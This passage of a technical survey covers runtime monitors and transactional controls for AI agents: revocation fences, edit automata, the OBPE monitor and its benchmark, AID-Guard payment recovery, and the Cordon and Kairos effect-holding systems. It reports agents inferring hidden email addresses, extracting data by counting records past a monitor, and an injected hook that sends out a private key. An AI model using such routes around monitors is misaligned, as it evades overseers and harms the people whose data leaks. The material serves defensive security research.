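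2. Each service installs a fence that rejects later requests relying on the retired grant.
3. Each service issues a receipt for every relevant request that it accepted before its fence. Some of these may have arrived after the cut. The service uses the order of events in its own log, so different services do not need matching clocks.
4. A verifier collects the services' reports and matches every message sent between them to a record that the recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it or it expired. Otherwise, two services could both report empty queues while a message was travelling between them.

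The verifier returns "quiescent" only if the evidence is complete. It returns "not quiescent" if it finds live work, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. A timeout never changes either of these results to "quiescent". If an outside service offers no way to find or block old requests, the result may stay indeterminate permanently.

The condition applies to work, whereas VERA's rule applies to agents, which matters when agents are shared. After the drafting agent's delegation ends, VERA's rule lets the reviewer keep the access it got from the colleague's agent. But any review the reviewer began for the drafting agent still relies on the withdrawn grant. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, that review must end unless the system moves it, in one atomic step, to a current grant that independently covers the same operation. If the review needed both grants together, the colleague's grant alone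 is not enough for it to continue.

Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases on one machine, without outside services. In the main comparison, a worker had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. The action still took effect in both cases that used only cancellation and in the one that used a cut without a fence. A cut followed by a fence blocked the action in both cases that used it. A separate checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records the researchers had deliberately falsified.

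The proof that a "quiescent" verdict is correct assumes a complete list of the services and channels that the withdrawn authority could reach. An operator therefore needs the same inventory for revocation as for complete mediation.

### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation does not reverse effects that a service accepted before its fence. Alice keeps a summary she has received, and an outside analysis company may keep the figures it was sent. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can also outlast access to its source, so an agent may keep using data it can no longer request.

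Some effects have a remedy, such as a refund for an unwanted purchase. In their work on budgets, Zhu and Wang treat such a remedy as a new action that needs its own authority and may fail. Even if the refund succeeds, the agents still exceeded the user's limit.

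## When the monitor changes a request, what makes the change correct?

A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action often has to block useful work. Suppose an agent has to summarise the open issues of one project, but asks the issue tracker for those of every project. Refusing the request protects the other projects but leaves the agent with nothing to summarise. The monitor could instead add a filter for the right project and let the request through. In other cases, it could return fewer records, remove a salary field from each record, redact a password from a block of text, or lower the amount of a purchase.

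When the monitor changes a request, the service carries out one that the agent never made. The designer therefore has to show that the new request obeys the policy and that the monitor doesn't change requests that already comply.

### Monitors that edit actions

Schneider's proof that monitors can enforce only safety properties concerns monitors that halt a program before a violation. Schneider regarded replacing a bad step with an acceptable one as a minor variation. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, showed that the power to change actions can make a large difference. They model a monitor as a machine that reads the actions a program proposes and outputs the actions that actually happen. There are four kinds:

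- A truncation automaton passes actions on until one would break the policy, then halts the program.
- A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can add actions or halt the program, but cannot drop a single action and continue.
- An edit automaton can both drop and add actions.

Ligatti and colleagues require two things of a monitor. Soundness means that its output always obeys the policy. Transparency means that if the proposed actions already obey the policy, the output has the same meaning as the input. Let $\sigma$ be a finite sequence of proposed actions, $M(\sigma)$ the monitor's output and $P$ the set of sequences that the policy allows. Then

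$$\text{soundness:}\;\; \forall \sigma:\; M(\sigma) \in P \qquad\quad \text{transparency:}\;\; \forall \sigma \in P:\; M(\sigma) \cong \sigma$$

The symbol $\cong$ relates sequences that have the same effect in a given system. In some systems, for example, closing a file twice has the same effect as closing it once. Soundness alone is too easy to achieve, because a monitor that never outputs anything is sound for every policy that permits doing nothing.

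A stricter form of transparency requires the monitor to pass on each action of a compliant program before it reads the next. If the program can propose any sequence, all four kinds of monitor then enforce exactly the safety properties. To see why, suppose a policy forbids $\sigma$ but allows some longer sequence that begins with $\sigma$. The monitor has to change $\sigma$ in case the program stops there, but if the program completes the longer sequence, the monitor should have passed on every action unchanged. It cannot do both, so it can enforce a policy only if no later action can repair a violation.

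With the looser form, an edit automaton can enforce any property that a program can evaluate on a finite sequence. It withholds actions until the whole sequence so far obeys the policy, then outputs everything it withheld. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. If a customer takes an apple before paying, the automaton withholds that action. It outputs both actions once the customer pays, but if the customer does something else, it issues a warning and drops the first action.

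This method works only if the program keeps proposing actions without waiting for their results, which an agent often cannot do. If the monitor in the report task held back the lookup of Alice's address, the agent would not know where to send its message. *Kairos* avoids this problem for some effects by giving the agent a stand-in result while the monitor holds back the real effect.

*A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) instead describes monitors that must respond to each event as it arrives. Such a monitor can change an action on its way to the system and a result on its way back. In one of the paper's examples, a program asks for a directory listing. The monitor passes on the request, receives the names `foo.txt` and `.hidden`, and returns only `foo.txt`. Edit automata cannot represent this change because their model contains actions but no results.

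A real monitor may also have less control than these models assume. For example, it cannot insert an action that needs a password it does not have. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) therefore classifies actions by how much control the monitor has over them. The monitor may be able to suppress or insert some actions and only observe others.

### What should replace a forbidden request?

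Transparency preserves compliant requests, but neither requirement determines which permitted output should replace a forbidden one. In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) found that this gap is wide when they tried and failed to derive the apple-market automaton from Ligatti and colleagues' own theorem.

The published automaton and one built by following the theorem's proof both treat compliant customers correctly, but they can differ when a customer breaks the rules. Suppose a customer takes one apple, browses without paying, then pays for two apples and takes them. The published automaton issues a warning about the first apple and lets the second purchase through. The other automaton outputs nothing, because no initial part of the customer's sequence ever becomes valid.

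The same freedom would be dangerous in a payment system. If an agent proposes a payment of €500 and the limit is €100, a sound and transparent monitor could pay €100, pay nothing, or pay €100 to a different supplier. The designer needs a further rule to exclude the last option, such as requiring that the monitor only narrow requests.

Monitors that edit requests can conflict when combined. Ligatti and Reddy ask what should happen if one policy requires a program to open file $f$ first and another requires it to open file $f'$ first, but they leave the general question open. Two halting monitors in a row, by contrast, enforce both their policies, as Schneider notes, because each can only rule out more executions.

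### Gate, request and reply

Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), the system that Millstone and colleagues describe, avoids such conflicts by permitting mainly changes that narrow an exchange and have a natural way to combine. It processes a call in stages:

1. The platform identifies the agent, and the monitor selects the policies that apply to it.
2. The gate permits the call, refuses it or holds it for a decision from outside the agent.
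3. Request shaping adds filters to a query, lowers the maximum number of records or restricts the values that a call would write.
4. The service runs the changed request.
5. Response shaping removes forbidden records, then forbidden fields, and then masks sensitive content in the fields that remain. A final step cleans up the surrounding message, including any errors.

The monitor has to filter records before it removes fields. A policy might limit an agent to reading its own team's issues and hide each assignee's name. If the monitor removed the names first, it could no longer identify the team's issues.

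Two policies control these stages. The owner policy comes from whoever is responsible for the data and limits what any agent may do with it. The agent policy applies to one agent and can only tighten that limit. In one of Millstone and colleagues' examples, the owner policy removes restricted fields from issues and holds updates to critical issues until the on-call lead approves them. The agent policy adds a filter for the agent's team and a cap of 100 records. A call that matches no permission in the owner policy fails, whatever the agent policy contains.

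### Two filters and two caps

Suppose an agent asks for up to 500 open issues. The owner policy allows only issues from the Apollo project and at most 200 records. The agent policy allows only issues that belong to the support team and at most 50 records. If $q'$ is the query that the monitor sends and $n'$ is the maximum number of records, then

$$q' = \text{open} \wedge \text{Apollo} \wedge \text{support}, \qquad n' = \min(500, 200, 50) = 50$$

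Applying the agent policy first would give the same result, because neither "and" nor the minimum depends on order. Applying a rule twice has the same effect as applying it once. A compliant request keeps its meaning. If the agent had asked for 20 open Apollo issues belonging to the support team, both filters would have been redundant and neither cap would have had an effect.

Without the agent policy, the query would have been $\text{open} \wedge \text{Apollo}$ with a cap of 200, so adding that policy narrowed both the filter and the cap. But the agent can still receive records that it would not have received without the policy. Suppose Apollo has 300 open issues, numbered in order, and the support team owns numbers 191 to 260. Under the owner policy alone, the agent receives issues 1 to 200. Under both policies, it receives issues 191 to 240, including 40 that were not in the first batch.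 This doesn't violate the owner's limit, because the owner policy already permitted a query for those 40 issues.

Millstone and colleagues therefore compare plans instead of replies. A plan contains the gate's decision, the changed request and the rules for changing the reply. One plan is no greater than another, written $\Pi_1 \preceq \Pi_2$, if every exchange that $\Pi_1$ allows is also allowed under $\Pi_2$. They prove three results:

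- Rule order: the same call, policies and trusted information always produce the same plan, whatever order the matching rules come in.
- Monotonicity: once the owner policy permits a call, adding a restriction cannot enlarge the plan.
- The owner's ceiling: for an owner policy $S$ and an agent policy $A$, $\Pi_{S,A} \preceq \Pi_S$.

All three follow from how restrictions combine. Filters combine by "and", caps by taking the minimum, and lists of permitted fields by intersection. If $m$ is the result of the existing restrictions on one part of the plan and $r$ is a new restriction, the new result is $m \wedge r \preceq m$. Since the agent policy can only add restrictions of this kind, the plan under both policies cannot exceed the plan under the owner policy alone. A new permission within a policy may allow more, and monotonicity does not cover that case.

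Masking text is an exception, because two masks can interfere with each other. Suppose one rule hides email addresses and another hides the company name "acme". If the email rule runs first, `john@acme.com` becomes `[email]`. If the company rule runs first, it becomes `john@[company].com`, which the email rule may no longer recognise, leaving John's name visible. OBPE runs masks in a fixed order and uses replacement text that cannot trigger a later mask, so the result doesn't depend on how someone ordered the rules. A pattern can still miss a secret written in an unexpected form.

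A secret can also arrive in two pieces if the reply is streamed. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) applies edit-automata theory to text that a language model generates piece by piece. Its monitor decides whether to suppress each piece before releasing it. Millstone and colleagues did not evaluate streamed replies.

### The five conditions

The three results depend on five conditions, which a deployment has to establish separately:

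1. The platform supplies the agent's identity, so the agent cannot claim another one. Every request and reply passes through the monitor, and the connector reveals every field that the policy may need to inspect or change.
2. The policies, data descriptions, credential and trusted information stay fixed during the comparison. The monitor refuses any call that the owner policy does not permit.
3. Each stage does what its definition requires. Added filters must narrow the query, the monitor must enforce the cap even if the service ignores it, and masks must run in their fixed order.
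4. Every change to a write is restrictive in the way that the service interprets it.
5. Each decision uses a single snapshot of trusted information, and a held call sends nothing to the service. If the system later releases the call, an authorised person must have approved exactly that call before its deadline, and the service must not carry it out twice.

The third condition is easy to break when a monitor edits a query as text. Suppose the agent asks for issues where "status is open OR priority is high", and the monitor adds "AND project is Apollo" to the end. Most query languages evaluate AND before OR, so the new query returns open issues from every project. To prevent this, the monitor has to put brackets around the agent's query before adding the restriction. If the connector cannot guarantee the right meaning in a query language, it must refuse the call.

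### Why writes are harder

Removing a field from a reply only withholds information, but removing one from a write may change what the service stores. Suppose an agent updates a customer's address and credit limit, and the policy forbids it to change the limit. If the service treats the request as a partial update, the monitor can remove the credit limit field and the stored limit will stay the same. If the service treats the request as a replacement for the whole record, removing the field will erase the stored limit. A service that treats an empty field as "no limit" would then give the customer unlimited credit.

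The fourth condition therefore lets the monitor omit a field only if the connector's description of the operation states that omitting it leaves the stored value unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor must refuse the call. It also may not fill a gap with a default, since that would write a value the agent never proposed.

Similarly, lowering a number does not always make a request more restrictive. Lowering a payment reduces the money at risk, but lowering the number of reviewers a software change needs weakens a protection, and lowering the number of days a company keeps its audit logs can destroy evidence. Each field's description must therefore specify whether higher or lower values are more restrictive before the monitor can clamp the value (force it within a limit).

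Clamping a value to the owner's limit can produce an unwanted action, even when the change is in the right direction. If the monitor lowers a €500 invoice payment to €100 to meet the limit, most of the invoice remains unpaid, and the agent may record it as settled. The limit doesn't ensure that a reduced action is still worth doing. For payments with a fixed purpose, refusing the call or holding it for approval is usually safer.

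Millstone and colleagues wrote code for both omitting optional fields and clamping numbers, but the released system cannot use either operation in practice. Its descriptions of Jira and ServiceNow, a platform for managing IT requests, don't declare any field safe to omit or any restrictive direction. Only artificial tests exercise the code. The evidence for the main operations varies considerably:

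| Operation | How several rules combine | Evidence from the released system |
|---|---|---|
| Filter a query | All filters apply | Tested through the whole system |
| Cap the number of records | The lowest cap applies | Tested through the whole system |
| Remove fields from a reply | Only fields that every rule allows remain | Tested through the whole system |
| Mask patterns in text | Masks run in a fixed order | Tested, but may miss secrets |
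| Remove fields the agent may not write | Every forbidden field goes | Tested on Jira's partial updates |
| Omit an optional field from a write | Refuse if omission is unsafe | Artificial tests only |
| Clamp a number in a write | The strictest limit applies | Artificial tests only |
| Hold a call for approval | The most restrictive decision applies | Holds the call but never releases it |
| Limit a total over many calls | A threshold over the history applies | Designed but not built |

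The released system exercises only one write operation, which removes fields that the agent may not write. This operation also depends on Jira's description being correct, because the monitor does not verify the statement that an omitted field keeps its old value.

### Should the agent know about the change?

An agent that doesn't know about a filter may mistake part of the data for all of it. If asked for the company's most urgent issue, it would report the most urgent one in Apollo. A warning that some records are missing would prevent this mistake but could reveal that protected records exist. Millstone and colleagues identify this conflict but don't resolve it. For writes, they recommend that the operator show the responsible user what changed.

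*MENTOR* (2026) instead blocks an unsafe call and returns advice, which may include corrected arguments or another call to make first. The agent then decides whether to make the corrected call, so the service never receives a request that the agent did not propose. However, this requires another step by the model, which may ignore the advice. These drawbacks seem acceptable for payments and other writes, where a silent change can leave the agent with a false record of what it did.

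A monitor may also need to change fewer requests if agents are shown its limits in advance. In Millstone and colleagues' production system, the monitor still checks every call, but each agent's tool list can reflect that agent's policy, so a forbidden field is left out of the tool's description as well as its replies.

### Testing the monitor

Millstone and colleagues all work for Redpanda Data, the company that built OBPE, and they assembled the benchmark themselves. They fixed the tasks, policies and scoring before the main run, which limited how much they could adjust the test to suit the results. The experiment used a simplified version of the company's system with mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow.

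The benchmark contains 71 tasks. The researchers ran each task three times in each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In the main comparison, all four received the same six written rules about handling data, with or without the monitor.

A trace failure means that protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change took effect. The researchers detected these failures from records of each run, and a separate model judged whether the agent had fulfilled the task. A run counted as safe and useful only if it completed permitted work through the expected tools, without a trace failure and without revealing a protected fact by paraphrasing it.

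| Outcome | No rules or monitor | Written rules | Written rules and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

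The written rules made agents much less likely to repeat a secret, but barely reduced how often they received one. An automatic reviewer of the agents' messages had the same weakness, because it read each message only after the tools had returned their data or made their changes. In tests with Claude Sonnet, 58.6% of runs with the reviewer still had a trace failure.

These raw percentages give extra weight to scenarios with many similar tasks. The 71 tasks form 35 groups, most with only one task and the largest with 12. When the researchers weighted each group equally, the monitor reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) and raised the share of safe and useful runs by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). When a second model judged the runs, the gain in safe and useful runs was 19.1 points.

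Much of the fall in fulfilled tasks was deliberate. The policies refused the requested operation in ten tasks and held it for approval in two, and agents with the monitor fulfilled none of these. Even a perfect agent could have fulfilled only 59 of the 71 tasks, or 83%. Agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the monitor should change the exchange, and 90.0% of the five in which it should leave it unchanged. Five tasks are too few to estimate how often the monitor would obstruct ordinary work.

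A further test with Claude Sonnet added the protections one group at a time:

| Protections | Runs without a trace failure | Tasks fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, query filters and record filters | 46.7% | 75.1% |
| Also removing fields | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Also masking whole fields and restricting writes | 88.6% | 65.7% |
| Also masking patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% |

Controls on whole records were not enough because many of the records an agent needed also contained information it should not see. The perfect score in the last row applies only to the secrets in this benchmark and does not show that pattern masking will find every secret in free text.

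In 20 tasks, another model played an attacker that could rephrase its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with only the written rules and in 2 of 227 with the monitor. The attacker did not know how OBPE worked and did not attack the connectors, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would stop an attacker who had studied the system.

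The experiment also violated the third condition. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the mock service mishandled a query after the monitor had combined the agent's filter with the policy's. The query became too broad in 65 of these trials, and in the others the records lost their order. Later stages still filtered the replies. Excluding all 116 trials changed the estimated reduction in trace failures only slightly, from 41.2 to 40.5 points. The error still shows that a correct proof about combined filters may not hold for the service that runs them.

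### Values that the agent worked out

Across all 1,065 trials with the full set of protections, four final answers contained a protected email address that the agent had never received. The agent had inferred each address from the person's visible name and the company's usual address format. In some cases, it wrote the address while explaining why it would not disclose it. The monitor had removed the field correctly, but removing a value does not establish noninterference.

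In another trial, an agent extracted information by counting records. The monitor hid the email field in replies, but the agent could still filter by it. The agent searched for addresses containing "@partner" and got a count of two, then searched for "yara" and "singh" and got a count of one for each. Every query was permitted and no reply contained an address, so the trial did not count as a trace failure. One of the two judging models classified the answer as revealing protected information, while the other classified it as revealing only the existence or category of such information.

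The narrowing rules do not prevent this leak, because the agent's own filters make each query narrower. Millstone and colleagues suggest returning approximate counts, withholding results for very small groups, or limiting how many related queries an agent can make, but they tested none of these. Banning every filter on a hidden field would also block legitimate policies, since an owner may need such a field to decide which records an agent can see. The monitor would have to distinguish the policy's filters from the agent's.

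## How can a change spread over several services be shown correct?

A monitor can handle every request correctly and still leave a company's records wrong. Suppose an agent has permission to pay an €80 invoice. It sends the money through a payment service, then sends a request to a separate accounts system to mark the invoice as paid. If the second request fails, the supplier has the money but the accounts still show a debt, and someone may pay the invoice again.

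A correct change must take the data from one valid state to another, come from an authorised procedure, and happen completely and only once.

### Valid states and approved procedures

The first two requirements go back to *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, which David Clark and David Wilson published in 1987. Military systems of the time mainly controlled who could read secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about preventing fraud and error, and they based their rules on bookkeeping. In their model, people can change important data only by running certified programs, called transformation procedures, and the system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data.

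Let $V$ be the set of valid states. In the invoice example, a state is valid if every paid invoice has exactly one payment and every unpaid invoice has none. Someone must certify that each procedure $T$ satisfies

$$s \in V \;\Rightarrow\; T(s) \in V$$

A separate procedure checks that the data is valid at the start. By induction, the data then stays valid however many procedures people run. The model also requires a log from which an auditor can reconstruct every change, and forbids anyone who certifies a procedure from running it.

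Another of Clark and Wilson's rules suits AI agents well. They treat whatever a user types as unverified, so a procedure must turn any such input into valid data or reject it. An agent's proposed call is input of this kind. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, apply a similar rule to plans that language models write. In their example, an agent must rearrange a family's car journeys after a flight delay. The new schedule has the right format, but it uses the off-peak driving time for a rush-hour trip and leaves out the grandmother's pickup. A program outside the model checks the schedule against the current state and a list of constraints, and rejects it for both faults. In two small trials, this program received 80 proposals from four models and committed none that broke a constraint. The program cannot catch a fault that the constraints don't cover.

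Clark and Wilson's induction also works only if every procedure finishes. Between the payment and the update to the accounts, the data is invalid, and a crash then would leave it that way.

### Why atomicity stops at the database

A database prevents half-finished changes through atomicity, the guarantee that either all of a transaction's changes take effect or none do. It typically writes the intended changes to a log, then adds one final entry that commits them all. After a crash, it completes the transactions that have this entry and undoes the rest. This works because one system controls all the data.

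The payment service and the accounts system keep separate records, and neither can undo the other's changes. They could use an atomic commit protocol, in which each service first confirms that it can complete its part, and a coordinator then tells both to commit or both to abort. Both services would have to support the protocol and keep their part ready while waiting for the coordinator's decision.

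An outbox is a weaker arrangement that needs less cooperation. The database saves its change and an outgoing message in one transaction, and another program sends the message later. A crash cannot lose the message, but the program may send it twice if it crashes before recording the first send. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) concludes that a database and an outbox cannot commit a remote effect atomically, and that the remote service has to recognise duplicates.

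A service can recognise retries if the caller attaches the same identifier, usually called an idempotency key, to every attempt at one action. The service performs the action once, stores the result and returns it for any later request with that identifier. A well-designed service also stores a fingerprint of the request and reports an error if the same identifier arrives with different contents.

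If a later step fails permanently, the system can try a compensating action, such as a refund. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method for long database tasks in *Sagas* (1987). Compensation can leave invalid data, however. Chang and Geng give an example in which the system reverses a reservation and refunds the customer after other items that depend on the reservation have shipped. Their system refuses any compensation that would leave a completed step without something it depends on. The definition of atomicity for agents in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) requires a failed task to reverse or compensate only its recoverable effects.

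### A payment that happens twice

Retry identifiers work when a program repeats the same request, but an agent may respond to a failure by making a new plan. In the invoice example, this could happen as follows:

1. The agent asks the service to pay the supplier €80 and attaches the identifier `invoice-114-a`.
2. The service makes the payment, but its reply gets lost and the request times out.
3. The agent concludes that the payment failed. It reads the invoice again, notices a €2 late fee and decides to pay €82.
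4. Since this is a different request, the agent's software attaches a new identifier, `invoice-114-b`.
5. The service has no record of that identifier, so it makes the second payment. The supplier has now received €162.

If the agent had reused the first identifier, a careful service would have reported an error because the amount had changed. The agent could also have asked whether the first payment existed. A "yes" would have been conclusive, but a "no" would not, because the original request might still have been on its way.

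The report task's rule of never returning an attempt would have blocked the second payment. But if the first payment really had failed, the invoice would have stayed unpaid.

### One effect, or proof that there was none

AID-Guard, the system that Tong and colleagues built, allows a replacement only after it has established what happened to the first attempt. It links every attempt at an approved action to one reservation, much as a shared budget reserves money for a purchase. If $\mathcal{E}(r)$ is the set of effects that result from reservation $r$, the property is

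$$|\mathcal{E}(r)| \le 1$$

After a timeout, the reservation stays in place and nobody can start a replacement. AID-Guard first queries the service for the outcome. If the payment went through, the action is complete. Otherwise, as in Zhu and Wang's budget system, AID-Guard needs a certificate that the attempt had no effect and never will have one, backed by a fence against late delivery. Once it has the certificate, it either releases the reservation or transfers it to exactly one new attempt.

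The argument for this property depends on whether the payment or the fence comes first at the service. If the payment comes first, the service reports it and AID-Guard cannot obtain a certificate. If the fence comes first, the service rejects the payment. A certified attempt therefore has no effect. Since only one successor can hold the reservation, at most one effect occurs in total.

The new attempt must repeat the approved request exactly, so the agent could not use it to pay €82. The changed amount would need a new approval, which would create a new reservation. The property counts effects separately for each reservation, so both payments could go through if the user approved the second while the first was unresolved. The approval screen should therefore show any unresolved payment for the same invoice.

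Retry identifiers also don't protect the first request. An attacker who changes the recipient after approval but before the request is sent can attach a fresh identifier, and the service has no earlier request to compare it with. AID-Guard therefore reloads the approved request just before sending it. If the approval depended on data that can change, the service must also confirm that the data is still at the approved version.

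To support recovery, a service has to provide:

- a stable identifier for each attempt, tied to its exact contents;
- a way to cancel an attempt that also blocks late delivery;
- a reliable answer to whether the attempt took effect or the service cancelled it;
- a record of that answer for as long as recovery might take.

If any of these is missing, AID-Guard leaves an unclear outcome unresolved and does not retry.

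### Proving the invoice change

With this property, the payment service and the accounts system can keep the invoice data valid without committing together. The accounts need a third status, "pending", and a wider definition of a valid state: an unpaid invoice has no payment, a pending invoice has at most one, and a paid invoice has exactly one. The procedure can then change an invoice in four ways:

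- Before requesting a payment, it changes the status from unpaid to pending, provided the invoice is still unpaid.
- While the invoice is pending, the service makes at most one payment.
- If the service confirms the payment, the status changes to paid.
- If the service certifies that there was no payment and never will be, the status returns to unpaid.

Each step leads from one valid state to another, so a crash between steps leaves valid data. A recovery program can find the pending invoices and query the service about each one. The proof fails if anyone can pay an invoice by another route. It also doesn't guarantee that the work finishes, because an invoice can stay pending forever if the service cannot determine the outcome.

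### How well AID-Guard has held up

Tong and colleagues tested the design in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. In 210 trials of normal payments, repeated requests, conflicting requests and similar cases, every result matched the one they had specified in advance. In 30 more trials, they cancelled an existing payment, checked that Stripe rejected a late confirmation, and then completed one replacement. In another 10, they crashed the system after Stripe had cancelled the payment but before AID-Guard had recorded the cancellation. After restarting, AID-Guard checked the outcome with Stripe before allowing a replacement.

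They also sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time in 30 trials. The cancellation won every time, so these trials never tested the case where the payment wins. Ten trials with the email service Resend produced no duplicates, but Resend keeps retry identifiers for only 24 hours, so the fence is reliable only for that long.

Removing the final check of the request and the service's state let substituted requests through. Removing the recovery fence caused no extra effects because the services' own protections still blocked duplicates, so this test provides little evidence about what the fence adds. The arguments for the properties are proof sketches, supported by a search of small models. The recovery model had 312 reachable states and covered one reservation with at most one replacement.

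The prototype is slow. A normal operation took a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without protection, and proving that an attempt had no effect took 14.5 seconds on average. Exact approvals also prevented a lot of ordinary work. On the AgentDojo benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks with AID-Guard and 41 without it, while Qwen3 Max completed 25 with it and 42 without. In most of the additional failures, the model called a permitted tool with arguments that differed from the approved ones. In a separate run, a looser form of approval, which let some arguments vary and allowed three uses, raised completed tasks from 12 to 22 for DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 for Qwen.

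### Holding effects until the task is checked

AID-Guard handles one effect at a time, but some mistakes appear only when several steps are considered together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may carry the key into the message.

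Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction, an idea Chen and colleagues relate to Clark and Wilson's well-formed procedures. The agent edits a private copy of its files, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results each step used. At the end, it checks the files, messages, permissions and chain of results together. If they pass, it copies the changes to the real files and releases the messages; otherwise, it discards the changes and the messages.

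The researchers built 45 workflows that each contained a harmful effect, and an unprotected agent completed it in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 workflows before the effect occurred and detected another 5 afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed these cases around failures that spread over several steps, so the result shows that Cordon can stop such failures but not how common they are.

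With Cordon, the average task took 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every risky action, compared with 25.6 seconds without it. When the reviewer rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because tasks ended early. Discarding an agent's changes took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume work in all 15 trials. Restoring files with the version-control tool Git failed in all 15, mainly because it left untracked files behind. On parts of two benchmarks of harmless tasks, the agent completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it.

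Cordon works with tool calls, so it cannot hold an effect from a tool it does not monitor. *Kairos* describes a system that instead runs the agent inside a small virtual machine and checks every file operation and network request that leaves it. The effects of a script the agent writes therefore go through the same check as those of a tool call. The system can release an effect, refuse it or defer the decision.

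For example, a coding agent follows an outside guide's instructions to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Many projects use such hooks, so the monitor lets the agent install it in a private copy. At the next save, the hook tries to send a private key to an attacker. The monitor blocks the request and now has the evidence to discard the hook too.

How the system holds an effect depends on whether the agent needs the result:

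- It applies file changes to a private copy, which the agent can keep using.
- It delays requests that would change something elsewhere, and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- It decides on requests for information before sending them, because the agent needs the real reply.

Fixed rules decide most cases and defer the rest to a separate language model. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the system reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% without protection. When the system refused every deferred effect instead of consulting the model, the agent completed 42.7%. On a related benchmark, an attacker that kept rewriting its instructions succeeded in 8.8% of cases.

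Holding several effects can confuse the agent. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, agents under attack completed 37.1% of their tasks with protection and 55.5% without it. The system can discard a change to a file, but it cannot remove the stand-in reply from the agent's context, so it has to tell the agent that the effect never happened. The extra decisions increased token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so these results test the rules and the deferral but not the virtual machine. In separate measurements, the virtual machine's checks added about 2 milliseconds per file operation and 1 millisecond per request.

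Neither system releases several outside effects atomically. If a checked task contains a payment and an email, the payment may go through while the email fails. Each system still needs retry identifiers and a recovery procedure for each service.

### What can change before the commit

The longer a system holds an effect, the more likely it is that the reasons for it will change. He and Yu describe an agent that orders supplies after checking the stock level, the supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. Each can go out of date in a different way:

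- **Data:** another order changes the stock level, so the quantity is wrong.
- **Evidence:** the certificate's issuer revokes it. The file is unchanged, so comparing its hash would not reveal the problem.
- **Policy:** the company lowers its spending limit.
- **Authority:** the manager withdraws the approval, but the program that places the order still has access to the database.

The agent may also record an order as placed before the database has committed it. He and Yu therefore treat that record as provisional until a receipt arrives.

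Two guarantees have been proposed for a change spread over several services. The strict one requires a moment when everything the agent was shown is still unchanged, and nothing it was shown may change from then until the order is permanently recorded. The weaker one lets these inputs change if the order is still acceptable under their current values.

The system must check all the current values together. Suppose an agent orders €50 of supplies when the company has already committed €20 of a €100 limit. If the commitments rise to €45, the order still fits, because the total is €95. If the limit instead falls to €80, the order also fits, because the total is €70. If both change, the total of €95 exceeds the €80 limit, even though the order passes when each change is checked separately.

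A final check is not enough if the values it checked can change before the commit. He and Yu's *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) ties an approval to particular evidence and a policy version, then checks for revocation and changes in the system just before execution. The stricter design in "When AI Agents Commit" also locks the relevant database records until the commit. For outside information, the issuer must promise to keep the value fixed until then. An expiry date does not guarantee this, because the issuer may revoke a certificate early.

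He and Yu compared their prototype with the strictest transaction setting of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. On its own, PostgreSQL accepted the order in every run in which the certificate, policy or authority had changed, because it has no record of these outside facts. The prototype added an average of 3.2 milliseconds to each commit. When 20% of transactions had out-of-date inputs, 80.1% of all transactions proceeded under the strict guarantee and 92.8% under the weaker one.

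The paper reports that the prototype gave the specified result in all 28 test scenarios, but one of these results is wrong as described. The weaker check accepted an order of 60 with existing commitments of 45 and a limit of 80, on the grounds that $60 + 45 \le 80$. The sum is 105, and the paper elsewhere uses the same numbers as an example of an order that the check must reject. Either the description contains an error or the prototype accepted an invalid order.

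### Effects that cannot be undone

The protection that a system can offer depends on the kind of effect:

| Effect | Before release | After release | What the service must support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a monitored file | Discard the private copy | Restore the saved version | A private copy and a saved original |
| Change to a remote record | Hold the request | Write the old value back, if nothing depends on the new one | Version checks and retry identifiers |
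| Payment | Hold or cancel it | Request a refund | Retry identifiers, status queries and cancellation that blocks late delivery |
| Message or other disclosure | Hold it | None: the recipient may have read or copied it | Retry identifiers to prevent duplicates |

A refund does not recover money from a fraudster who has already withdrawn it, and a disclosure has no equivalent remedy.

A request that only reads data can still disclose something. If an agent searches an outside website for a customer's name, the site receives the name with the request. The system therefore has to decide whether to allow the search before sending it. It cannot give the agent a stand-in reply and decide after seeing the rest of the task, because the agent needs the real search results to continue.

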